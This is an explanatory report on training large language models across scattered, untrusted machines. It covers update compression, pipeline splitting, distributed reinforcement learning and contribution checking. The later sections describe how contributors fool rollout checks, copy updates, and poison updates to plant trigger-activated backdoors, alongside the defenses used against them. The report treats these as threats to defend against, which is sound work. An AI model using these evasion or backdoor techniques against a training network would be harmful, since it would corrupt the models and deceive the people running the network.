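DeMo compresses every update but sends one at each step, while DiLoCo sends few updates but at nearly full size. SparseLoCo combines the two approaches. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient after H steps, as in DiLoCo. It then adds the error-feedback buffer, picks the largest entries in each block, quantizes them to 2 bits and sends them. All replicas average what they receive and apply the result directly.

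This procedure omits DiLoCo's outer momentum, which Sarfi and colleagues found they had to remove. When they added sparsification to DiLoCo, the loss rose steeply as they sent fewer entries, with or without error feedback. They attribute this to the momentum repeating the few large entries it receives, which then dominate later updates. SparseLoCo does not need the momentum because its error-feedback buffer also accumulates past changes and so has much the same effect. In support, they removed the momentum from ordinary DiLoCo, and the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. They then gave each replica its own momentum and repeatedly deleted its largest entries, which is roughly what sending them does to an error-feedback buffer, and the loss stayed at 2.76.

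The main comparison used the 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and eight replicas. The last column below multiplies the size of each update by the number of synchronizations.

| Method | Entries sent | Synchronizations | Loss | Total sent per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, every step | 100% | 2,445 | 2.69 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 163 | 2.76 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, every step | 0.78% | 2,445 | 2.83 | 24 GB |
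| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 163 | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 163 | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending almost 900 times less data. Sarfi and colleagues also combined it with Streaming DiLoCo's staggered schedule on a 1-billion-parameter model, which cut the largest single exchange to a third of its size without raising the loss.

### One update over a 100 Mbps link

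Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that replicas sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries. At 14 bits per entry, 2 for the value and 12 for the position, each block takes 896 bits. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, or 146 times as many. The factor of 146 already includes the saving from quantization, so multiplying it by the fourfold saving from 8-bit numbers would count quantization twice.

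Applied to the model with 10 billion parameters, these methods give the following upload times:

| Format | Size of one update | Upload at 100 Mbps | Per training step, H = 30 | Per training step, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 320 gigabits | 3,200 s | 107 s | 32 s |
| 8-bit numbers | 80 gigabits | 800 s | 27 s | 8 s |
| Covenant-72B's format | 2.2 gigabits | 22 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

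INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, sent its updates as 8-bit numbers and synchronized every 100 inner steps, while Covenant-72B synchronized every 30. The savings from compression and infrequent synchronization multiply, so Covenant-72B's format, combined with its 30 inner steps, reduces uploads by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending every gradient in full.

Compression saves somewhat less on downloads, because each replica has to fetch every other replica's update. In a run with 20 replicas, that means 19 updates, or about 42 gigabits, which take seven minutes to download at 100 Mbps. With more than about 37 replicas, the sparse updates would together be larger than a single averaged update in 8-bit numbers.

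By the same arithmetic, Covenant-72B's reported synchronization time is too short for its stated bandwidth. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronization took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of training, for nodes limited to "500 Mb/s" down and "110 Mb/s" up. One compressed update of a 72-billion-parameter model is almost 16 gigabits, so uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The reported time roughly fits if the units are megabytes, which are eight times as large. In that case the run depended on connections of several gigabits per second, far beyond ordinary home service.

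Epoch AI estimates that adding 4-bit numbers and 25 percent sparsification to INTELLECT-1's setup would in theory allow a model eight times larger. The estimate multiplies a factor of 2 from the smaller numbers by a factor of 4 from sending only a quarter of the entries, but it omits the data needed to record the positions of those entries. Even an ideal code needs about 3.2 bits of position data for each entry sent, so the actual gain would be closer to 4.4 times.

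### Where the losses add up

The savings multiply, but combining the methods can also do more damage to the model. Quantization to 2 bits does almost no harm when used with error feedback. Sparsification does more harm as the replicas synchronize less often. When Sarfi and colleagues kept sending 3.12 percent of the entries, the loss with eight replicas rose from 2.70 at H = 15 to 2.83 at H = 50 and 2.96 at H = 100. Longer rounds cover more text and presumably make important changes to more parameters, so the replicas have to send more entries. At H = 100 the best share was 25 percent. That is eight times as many entries as at H = 15, while the replicas synchronized only about seven times less often, so the longer interval saved no traffic and still produced a worse model.

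Adding replicas also raises the loss, as it does in plain DiLoCo. The table shows the lowest loss reached at any level of sparsification for the 512-million-parameter model. Ordinary training of that model reached 2.69.

| Inner steps | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

The scaling formula of Charles and colleagues should roughly convert these differences in loss into differences in compute, since its prediction of 2.67 for a model of this size is close to the measured 2.69. By that formula, the 2.70 in the top left corner is equivalent to needing about 8 percent more compute, and the 2.88 for 32 replicas and 50 steps is equivalent to needing four times as much. Most of that larger penalty comes from infrequent synchronization rather than compression, since plain DiLoCo had an even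 higher loss of 2.93.

Larger models may fare better. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo reached 2.36 against 2.34 for ordinary training, a much smaller gap than at 512 million. At 72 billion parameters, there is no ordinary run on the same data for comparison. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, and Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully controlled.

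### Low-rank methods and LoRDO

Low-rank methods have had less success with infrequent synchronization, though work on them continues. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (September 2026) combines PowerSGD with Streaming DiLoCo. To reduce communication, DiLoCo does not share AdamW's running statistics between replicas. In *Lordo* (February 2026), Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues argue that mathematical guarantees of convergence require sharing them. Their method, LoRDO, keeps the statistics in low-rank form, which reduces both the memory they take up and the data sent.

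The low-rank directions are hard to choose. If each replica picks its own, the choice is noisy because it is based on a small batch of data. If all replicas share directions computed from the averaged pseudo-gradient, every update stays within those directions, so the next choice gives the same directions and learning stalls. LoRDO shares the directions but adds a little of the full gradient to every local step, which lets training move outside them.

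Jovanović and colleagues tested LoRDO on a 720-million-parameter model with four replicas that synchronized every 32 steps. They claim 10 times less communication than low-rank training that synchronizes at every step, with under 1 percent higher perplexity (10.41 against 10.34). They also claim about 25 times less communication than ordinary full-rank training, but LoRDO's perplexity was almost 6 percent higher than the 9.85 that full-rank training reached.

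Low-rank compression also contributes little to the communication savings. Synchronizing every 32 steps would by itself cut traffic 32 times for a method such as DiLoCo, which shares only pseudo-gradients. LoRDO still sends the pseudo-gradients in full, because the added gradient makes it impossible to split them into thin factors, and it also sends the compressed statistics. It therefore reduces the bandwidth needed to share the statistics, but saves none for a developer who does not share them. In smaller tests, models with rank 8 also got much worse than models with rank 128 as the interval between synchronizations grew from 32 to 1,024 steps.

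## Can a model be split across weak and unreliable machines?

Every method described so far, from DiLoCo to SparseLoCo, requires each replica to hold the whole model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the parameters and AdamW's two running statistics take 120 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, five times the memory of a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Covenant AI required each participant in its 72-billion-parameter run to supply eight B200s, a recent data-center chip. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting such a machine costs about $50 an hour. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, a startup that builds a competing system that splits the model.

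Pipeline parallelism removes the memory limit, but activations have to cross the network for every batch, so the operator can't save traffic by synchronizing less often. In Snewin's example in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a 7.5-billion-parameter model has one layer on each node. An RTX 3090 processes a sequence of 4,000 tokens in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds, then needs about five seconds to send the result over a 100 Mbps link. An operator can narrow this gap by giving each machine more to compute per transfer or by making the transfers smaller.

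### The square-cube law

Larger models do more computation for each number sent between machines. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law of distributed training in *SWARM Parallelism*. In their example, a stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends the n × n result to the next stage. Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight but the traffic only by four.

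The same reasoning works for a single token in a language model. Let d be the model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token between layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report on Pluralis's training system of that name, count about 12d² parameters in a typical layer. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, and a node in the middle of the pipeline sends d activations forward and d gradients back:

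- operations per token and layer = 6 × 12d² = 72d²
- numbers sent per token = 2d
- operations per number sent = 36d

Computation grows with the square of the model's width, while traffic between nodes grows only in proportion to the width. The table shows the effect for a chip that sustains 20 trillion operations a second, assuming one layer per node and 16 bits per number.

| Width | Operations per token | Bits sent per token | Upload speed that keeps the chip busy |
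|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.2 billion | 131,000 | 2.2 Gbps |
| 8,192 | 4.8 billion | 262,000 | 1.1 Gbps |
| 16,384 | 19.3 billion | 524,000 | 0.5 Gbps |

Ryabinin and colleagues measured how much of the time V100s, an older data-center chip, stayed busy when connected by 500 Mbps links. The chips were busy 32 percent of the time with a model 4,096 wide and 82 percent with one 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, lowered these figures to 15 and 60 percent.

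The law gives weak machines only limited help. A single layer 16,384 wide has 3.2 billion parameters and takes about 39 gigabytes of memory with AdamW's statistics, which is more than a gaming card holds. A faster chip also needs proportionally more bandwidth, so making the chip ten times as fast cancels the benefit of making the model ten times as wide.

### Routing around slow and missing machines

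An ordinary pipeline runs at the pace of its slowest node and stops when any node fails. SWARM, the system that Ryabinin and colleagues built, assigns several nodes to each stage and picks a new route for every batch:

1. Each node announces which stage it serves in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines store jointly.
2. A trainer, a small program that needs no GPU, reads the directory. For each stage it chooses the node with the least accumulated processing time, so a node that works twice as fast gets twice as many batches.
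3. If a node doesn't respond, the trainer sends the batch to another node in the same stage and ignores the silent one until it announces itself again.
4. Every five minutes, the system moves a node from the least busy stage to the busiest one, where it downloads the current parameters from its new neighbors.

The team tested the last step by replaying 32 hours of recorded node arrivals and departures in a simulation. Without rebalancing, the pipeline reached 83 percent of the best possible throughput overall but only 45 percent in the final hour, because some stages had lost too many nodes. With rebalancing, it reached 96 percent overall and 89 percent in the final hour.

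The SWARM researchers then trained a model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, low-end cloud GPUs that the provider could reclaim at any moment. Its learning curve resembled that of a conventional run on 128 A100s, a much faster chip. However, the model was unusual because it reused each set of parameters in 16 layers, which gave every node far more to compute per transfer. With this design, the T4s reached 92 percent of the throughput they would have had with a perfect network. With an ordinary model, they reached 46 percent and A100s only 32 percent, even with activations compressed to 8 bits per number. SWARM had solved much of the reliability problem, but ordinary models still needed far stronger compression.

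### Compressing activations

The methods that shrink gradients work badly on activations. Error feedback lets a replica send the remainder of a gradient later, but the next stage of a pipeline needs its input immediately, and any error in that input passes through all the remaining layers. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that such errors can grow exponentially with depth when the weights and activations are large enough. In their test, an eight-layer model failed to train at 100-fold compression, both when they sent only the largest entries and when they sent a low-rank approximation. Quantization, which can shrink 16-bit numbers at most 16-fold, also failed.

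Their alternative, a Subspace Network, restricts the model so that its activations are compressible from the start. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which begins as the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before any processing. Suppose this list has four numbers and each layer may add only multiples of the pattern (1, 2, 0, −1). If one layer adds the pattern twice and the next adds it once, the additions sum to (3, 6, 0, −3), and a node can send that sum as the number 3. The receiving node looks up the embedding itself and adds it back. The real version uses 40 patterns for lists of 4,096 numbers, so a node sends 40 numbers per token, about 100 times fewer. Gradients return in the same compressed form.

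Ramasinghe and colleagues call this compression lossless. The transfer does lose no information, but the compression restricts the model, because no layer can add anything outside the 40 patterns. They argue that this restriction does little harm because the relevant matrices drift toward a small number of patterns even in ordinary training.

In the main test, they split a 2-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs. With compression, it processed 592 tokens a second over 80 Mbps links, compared with 603 over 100 Gbps links and 36 over the slow links without compression. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs across North America, Europe and Asia, over links as slow as 60 Mbps. It trained about as fast as a run inside a single cloud region, while the same distributed setup without compression was 13 times slower. The best evidence on quality comes from a smaller, 640-million-parameter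 model trained on 12 billion tokens, about the amount that earlier research recommends for its size. Its perplexity was 12.53, compared with 12.61 for the uncompressed version.

Macrocosmos's Residual Bottleneck Model (ResBM) adds a small network at the end of each stage to compress the activations into a short list of numbers, and another at the start of the next stage to expand them. Both learn along with the rest of the model. Earlier designs of this kind trained poorly, probably because they interrupted the running total, which also gives gradients a direct path back through the layers. ResBM leaves a narrow part of that path open.

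Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, compressed the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model 128-fold. After 26 billion tokens its perplexity was 21.77, against 21.75 for the uncompressed model. But the team trained the compressed model with Muon, a newer optimizer, and the uncompressed one with AdamW. Their experiments show that Muon also speeds up uncompressed training and that compressed ResBM models do clearly worse with AdamW, so the better optimizer may have made up for some of the quality lost to compression. In a separate speed test, the compressed model with Muon ran over 80 Mbps links at 90 percent of the speed of an uncompressed model over 10 Gbps links.

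Macrocosmos then tried a milder 64-fold compression on Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages. Each copy of a stage ran on one A100, and the chips were spread across five US data centers. Compression cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, reducing the upload time from about 1.3 seconds to 0.02 at the run's median speed of 856 Mbps. Cruz reports that the run reached about 65 percent of the speed the same chips would have had in one place. The company stopped the run after two days to save money, when the model had barely begun to learn, so the result is evidence about speed but not about model quality.

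### Do the losses multiply with every stage?

A modest loss at each boundary would be serious if the losses compounded. If each boundary reduced a run's efficiency by 8 percent, a pipeline with eight stages, and therefore seven boundaries, would keep 0.92⁷, or 56 percent, of its efficiency. One with 32 stages would keep less than 8 percent.

The experiments by Ramasinghe and colleagues are evidence against compounding on that scale. Their method fell no further behind uncompressed training with 16 layers than with 8, and the 8-billion-parameter model that kept pace with uncompressed training had 32 stages. There is also good reason to expect this, because a Subspace Network computes the same result on 32 machines as on one, apart from rounding, so the transfers add no error that could build up. ResBM does discard information at each boundary, but the layers on either side can learn to compensate.

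Evidence from long training runs is weaker. In 2026, Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter Subspace Network over the internet for 40 days, and its loss stayed close to that of a reference model trained on a dedicated cluster. Avraham and colleagues used the same compression in the reference model to isolate the effects of distributing the work, so the comparison can't measure any harm from the compression itself.

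The loss of speed is easier to document. Orion's 65 percent covers only the time the chips spent training. They also spent about 22 of every 122 minutes synchronizing, which lowers the overall figure to roughly 53 percent of what a cluster with instant synchronization would achieve. Pluralis's run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. Both figures are close to the hypothetical 56 percent, but they mostly seem to reflect waiting and uneven hardware. An operator can recover some of the waiting time by keeping more batches in the pipeline, which would not fix a loss caused by accumulated error.

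### Keeping copies of a stage consistent

When several nodes hold the same stage of a pipeline, their copies of its layers drift apart, as in data parallelism. In 2025, Pluralis had the copies average compressed gradients at every step of Node0, its first public run. Snewin reports that this easily went wrong. If one of three nodes drops out during the exchange, the other two average only two thirds of the gradient values. Some nodes averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

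For the 2026 run, Pluralis switched to a method from *AsyncMesh* (2026) that lets stages and replicas continue without waiting for one another and that matched synchronous training in the paper's experiments. Every 20 steps, the replicas of a stage average a different 5 percent of their parameters in the background, so covering all the parameters takes 400 steps. For a stage with four layers, each round involves at most about 2 gigabits, and at the run's pace a round occurs roughly every 16 minutes.

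As in Streaming DiLoCo, the nodes keep training during a round, so the average is out of date when it arrives. Suppose a parameter is 1.00 in one node's copy when the round starts, and the average across all copies is 1.04. By the time the node receives the average, training has moved its own value to 0.97. The node adds the difference between the average and its old value, 0.04, and continues from 1.01. Replacing its value with 1.04 would erase the progress it made during the round.

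### How Agora handles mixed and failing hardware

Agora builds on SWARM's trainers and routing. Avraham and colleagues divided the 2026 model into seven stages and opened the five middle ones to outside contributors. Each contributor needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200 Mbps download connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation cards, except for one data-center GPU model.

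Node0's trainers send one sequence at a time, and each node merges as many waiting sequences as its memory can hold, which lets small and large GPUs share a stage. New nodes start at the back of the queue. SWARM had put them at the front to learn their speed quickly, but in Node0 this kept sending work to slow machines that had just joined. A node that misses two of three averaging rounds shuts itself down.

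Joining takes time because the parameters a new machine downloads are already out of date. For its first 400 steps, the machine only receives averages. For the next 100, it processes real batches to build up its optimizer's statistics but adds nothing to the averages. At about 49 seconds per step, this takes almost seven hours, so someone who lends a gaming PC for an evening would contribute nearly nothing.

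The run maintained a throughput of about 170,000 tokens a second through 669 arrivals and 607 departures, with two temporary drops. One drop came after a single stage lost many machines, which slowed the whole pipeline. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated speed differences of up to ten to one between nodes, but degraded when fewer than about 85 percent of nodes took part in averaging.

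Compression also made latency matter more than bandwidth. A sequence's activations take 671 megabits uncompressed and about 7 compressed, which a 200 Mbps link carries in about 34 milliseconds, less than the permitted delay. Avraham and colleagues found that bandwidth above the minimum did not raise throughput, while latency and the type of GPU limited it. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company tested a version in September 2026 that routes activations directly between nodes instead of through trainers.

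The 2026 run combined weak machines with nodes operated by Pluralis. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which made up 30 percent of the pooled computing power, and kept four of its nodes in each middle stage. Only its nodes calculated the averages, because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized in this respect.

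They also claim that no single party has the full weights. That is true of contributors, who each held one stage, but hardly of Pluralis, whose nodes covered all seven stages and saved regular checkpoints. A government that wanted to stop the run or obtain the model could have approached a single company.

### Dividing a model by experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided among machines, because many of their parameters come in separate groups called experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) presents SPES, a method in which each node trains a different subset of the experts and the nodes synchronize the results. This reduces the memory each device needs and the traffic between devices. But each expert is trained on less text, which SPES counters by merging experts during an early warm-up phase.

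Models with 2 and 7 billion parameters performed about as well as comparable conventionally trained models. The largest, with 9 billion, started from an existing model instead of from scratch. All were trained on fewer than 500 billion tokens, using clusters with weak links between them rather than home computers.

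## Can strangers' machines do the work of reinforcement learning?

Pre-training over the internet is difficult because the machines must keep exchanging results. Reinforcement learning has much less of this problem because most of its computing goes into generating answers, which each machine can do independently.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. One step goes as follows:

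1. Worker machines load the current model and generate rollouts, which are complete answers to a set of problems. Each problem gets several.
2. A program scores each rollout. For a math problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it runs tests. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The trainer, a cluster that holds the official copy of the weights, subtracts the average score for a problem from each rollout's score. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
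4. The trainer computes gradients and changes the weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The trainer sends out the new weights, and the workers start on the next problems.

If the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the average score is 0.25. Before any rescaling, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

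Generating and scoring rollouts suits outside contributors. A worker holds only the weights, which take 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Training the same model with AdamW in 32-bit numbers takes 512 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A rollout of 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes each is only 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds. The only large transfer is the new weights, which every worker needs after every step.

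### Why slightly outdated weights will do

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the workers wait for new weights and the trainer waits for new rollouts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the workers keep generating rollouts with their current weights while the next version downloads, and the trainer keeps learning from rollouts generated with an older version.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) argue that this delay does less harm than a delay in applying gradients. The trainer still computes each gradient on its current weights, and only the text it learns from is old. A correct solution is also correct whichever version of the model wrote it. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, and its rewards rose along the same curve as in synchronous training. They leave open how well longer delays would work.

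Instability was a bigger problem in Jaghouar and colleagues' larger models. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under an earlier version. The standard rule caps this ratio for tokens from good rollouts but not for tokens from bad ones, so a single token with a ratio of 100 could count a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. They traced many sudden spikes in training to the missing cap and capped the ratio at 4.

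### INTELLECT-2

In spring 2025, Prime Intellect used these methods to train INTELLECT-2 with machines that anyone could contribute. It started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing nodes, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announcement says that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. Although the network was open to strangers, Prime Intellect ran the trainer, the servers that passed on the weights and the program that assigned tasks.

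Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems, drawn from a set of 259,000 math and 26,000 coding tasks. If all 16 rollouts for a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The system therefore discarded such groups and requested more rollouts until it had a full batch. The team had also removed easy problems in advance, those that a smaller model solved in more than 75 percent of its attempts. In an earlier experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards had barely improved without such filtering.

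Discarding rollouts adds no work for the trainer and gives the contributors more to do. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training. This is hard to believe as a count of operations, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so contributors would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every one the trainer used. The figure may instead compare the capacity of the chips. Epoch AI explains that memory speed limits generation, which therefore takes more chip time than its operation count alone would require. By either measure, someone who inspected only the trainer would have missed about four fifths of the computing power.

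The weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers. In the main run, the trainer had a full batch of checked rollouts about 29 minutes later, or 43 minutes after sending out the weights. Each training step took about 21 minutes, so this delay fits the team's choice to train on rollouts two steps old.

That broadcast required about 590 Mbps. Over a 100 Mbps connection, downloading the 62 gigabytes of weights would have taken 83 minutes, or almost four training steps, and the system usually rejected rollouts from outdated versions of the model. Gaming cards were good enough for INTELLECT-2, but many home internet connections were probably too slow.

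### Checking that a rollout is genuine

A contributor could save money by running a smaller model than the one assigned. Simply repeating the work would not settle the matter, because different chips produce slightly different numbers from the same model. Prime Intellect's check, TOPLOC, allows for these differences:

1. While the worker generates, it records the model's final internal state at regular intervals and compresses the largest values into a short code.
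2. The worker submits the codes along with the rollout.
3. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model and recomputes the internal states.
4. The validator accepts the rollout if the two sets of values agree within a tolerance. Otherwise the network expels the worker.

The codes take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. In the tests that *TOPLOC* (2025) describes, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Validation takes little computing time because a model can read a finished text in one pass but has to write it one token at a time. Validators can also check only a random sample, since workers don't know which rollouts will be in it.

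The largest trial of the method generated rollouts but did not train a model on them. In June 2025, Prime Intellect invited anyone with suitable hardware to help build a public collection. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs produced four million rollouts in three days. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 were too large for most of the machines, so groups of machines ran them with pipeline parallelism. The check wrongly flagged 37 rollouts, and the median compute used for checking was one twenty-fifth of that used for generating. Almost 60 percent of the GPUs were H100s or H200s in eight-chip servers, so evidently many contributors had data-center hardware.

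A matching code shows that the correct model read the text, but not that it wrote it. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, an account of an open reinforcement learning network that used a similar code, describes two attacks that exploited this. Some contributors had a small model write the answers, then ran the correct model over them once to produce valid codes. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to give away the solution, so that the model no longer had to reason. Neither attack required guessing the code, which a cheat would have had about one chance in 10⁴⁴ of doing.

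The usual defense is to check the probability the correct model assigns to each token. If another model wrote the text, some of these probabilities tend to be close to zero. INTELLECT-2 included a test of this kind. Honest rollouts sometimes look suspicious too, so Templar Research bans a contributor only when a large share of its rollouts fail. The team concedes that it has not ruled out some attacks, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and the large one accepts or rejects each token.

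INTELLECT-2's workers also scored their own rollouts. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list test only whether a reported score falls within set limits, so a contributor could presumably have marked a wrong answer as right. Templar Research's validators recompute the scores, which is easy for math problems but would take more computation for long programming tasks. Checking gradients from strangers is harder still because there is no finished text to read.

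### Did the training improve the model?

| Test | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B (starting model) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 |

Jaghouar and colleagues report small gains. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain of 2.2 percentage points on the 2024 test amounts to less than one problem. The two models also received different prompts, because the team specified a thinking length in INTELLECT-2's prompts.

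Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model", citing *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That study first appeared in April 2025, a month before Prime Intellect released the model, so any result for INTELLECT-2 would have been added later. The study found that scores on math tests vary with random seeds, prompt formatting and hardware, so differences as small as those in the table could reverse under different test conditions. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the decentralized setup or reinforcement learning more generally.

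Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) argues that the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already been through so much reinforcement learning that little improvement was left, and suggests starting from a better model. That is plausible, but it also means the run could hardly have shown that decentralized training works as well as ordinary training. Testing that requires training the same model both ways.

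Templar Research did this with a much smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated the rollouts, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a standard test, rose from 12.7 to 47.6 percent. Its results on three math tests closely matched those of a centralized run with similar settings and fresh rollouts, even though the decentralized rollouts were up to eight updates old. The team cautions that one run of each kind can't establish statistical significance.

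*Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a larger comparison, in which the startup Nous Research post-trained a 36-billion-parameter model twice, once conventionally and once on 24 nodes of its Psyche network, spread over several data centers. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. The nodes exchanged compressed gradients rather than rollouts, so the result is mainly evidence about data parallelism during post-training, not about reinforcement learning. The two runs also used different optimizers, which may explain the difference in scores.

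### Sending less of the model

In November 2025, Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters, which it trained without outside contributors. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report, describes asynchronous reinforcement learning with a version of the same software, but Epoch AI notes that the run was centralized. Epoch AI still expects its success to help larger decentralized runs. The run suggests that the training method scales, but it did not test slow connections or dishonest workers. At INTELLECT-2's broadcast speed, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 45 minutes to reach the workers.

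Research from 2026 suggests a way to avoid this delay. Each step of reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights at the precision workers use, so *AuroraRL* (2026), which reports such sparse updates across several families of models, proposes sending only the changes. Pluralis used the same idea in July 2026 for a run over home internet connections. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* explains that 14 Macs in four countries generated the rollouts, and one B200 in a data center trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

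The Macs stored each weight rounded to 8 bits. The trainer kept a more precise copy, and most of its changes were too small to alter the rounded value. A typical new version changed 0.55 percent of the rounded weights. The trainer sent only those, in an update of 82 megabytes instead of the full 9 gigabytes, which cuts the download over a 100 Mbps connection from 12 minutes to about 7 seconds. The Macs ended up with exactly the same weights as they would have from a full download.

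Joining was also quick. A new Mac downloaded the latest full copy of the weights and the updates since then, and one was generating with the current weights after 124 seconds. A new machine in Pluralis's 2026 pre-training run needed almost seven hours to start contributing.

The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of 16 million paper abstracts. Its accuracy on questions it had not seen in training rose from 29 to 63 percent. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. There was no centralized run for comparison. Miahi, whose laptop was one of the 14 Macs, describes no check for dishonest rollouts, so the run tests consumer hardware and slow connections but not cooperation among strangers.

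Each Mac also had to hold the whole model, and anyone taking part could have copied it. Miahi argues that thousands of Macs could join such a run, but one B200 could use the output of only 13 or 14 Macs. At that ratio, training on the output of 10,000 Macs would take more than 700 B200s, and the current software requires all of them to be in a single cluster.

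## How does an open network check contributions and resist sabotage?

Pre-training updates are harder to check than rollouts, and organizers of earlier runs avoided the problem by choosing who took part. As Lidin and colleagues note in their report on Covenant-72B, both INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience accepted only approved contributors. Covenant AI instead used a permissionless network, which anyone may join without approval, and paid contributors in cryptocurrency. Such a network has to expect four kinds of misbehavior:

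- **Claiming payment without work.** Snewin gives the example of a node that sends random gradients, which cost far less to produce than correct ones.
- **Copying.** Contributors to Covenant AI's runs put their updates in online storage that everyone can read, so one of them could download another's update and submit it before the deadline.
- **Posing as many.** One person registers several times, sends the same update under each name and collects several payments.
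- **Poisoning.** A contributor sends an update that damages the model or plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase.

People who skip or copy work want money, so a network can deter them by making cheating unprofitable. This may not deter a saboteur, who could be willing to lose money.

### Scoring updates by their effect

Covenant AI's checking system is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its first use, in a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator, who holds a copy of the model, tries out a contributor's update and measures how much it lowers the loss:

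LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − β × Δ)

L is the loss on a small sample of text, θ the shared parameters, Δ the update, and β a step size smaller than the one used in training. If the loss is 2.700 before the update and 2.698 after it, the score is 0.002. An update made of random numbers usually scores zero or less. The test needs only forward passes, so it takes much less computation than repeating the contributor's training, but the validator still needs hardware that can run the whole model. In the first run, validators could test only five contributors per round.

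Scores vary from round to round even when a contributor changes nothing. The validator therefore ranks the contributors it has just tested and uses the ranking to update each one's long-term rating, as multiplayer games do for players. In simulations, a contributor who processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one who processed 400,000, and the rating of a contributor who had fallen three rounds behind dropped. The simulations did not include anyone trying to fool the score.

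To catch copying, the validator assigns each contributor a different portion of text. It then checks whether the contributor's update lowers the loss more on that portion than on randomly chosen text, records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average. Someone who trained on the assigned text should have a positive average. A copier's average should be near zero, because the copied update was trained on different text. The final score is the rating multiplied by this average, so a copier scores close to zero however good the copied update is.

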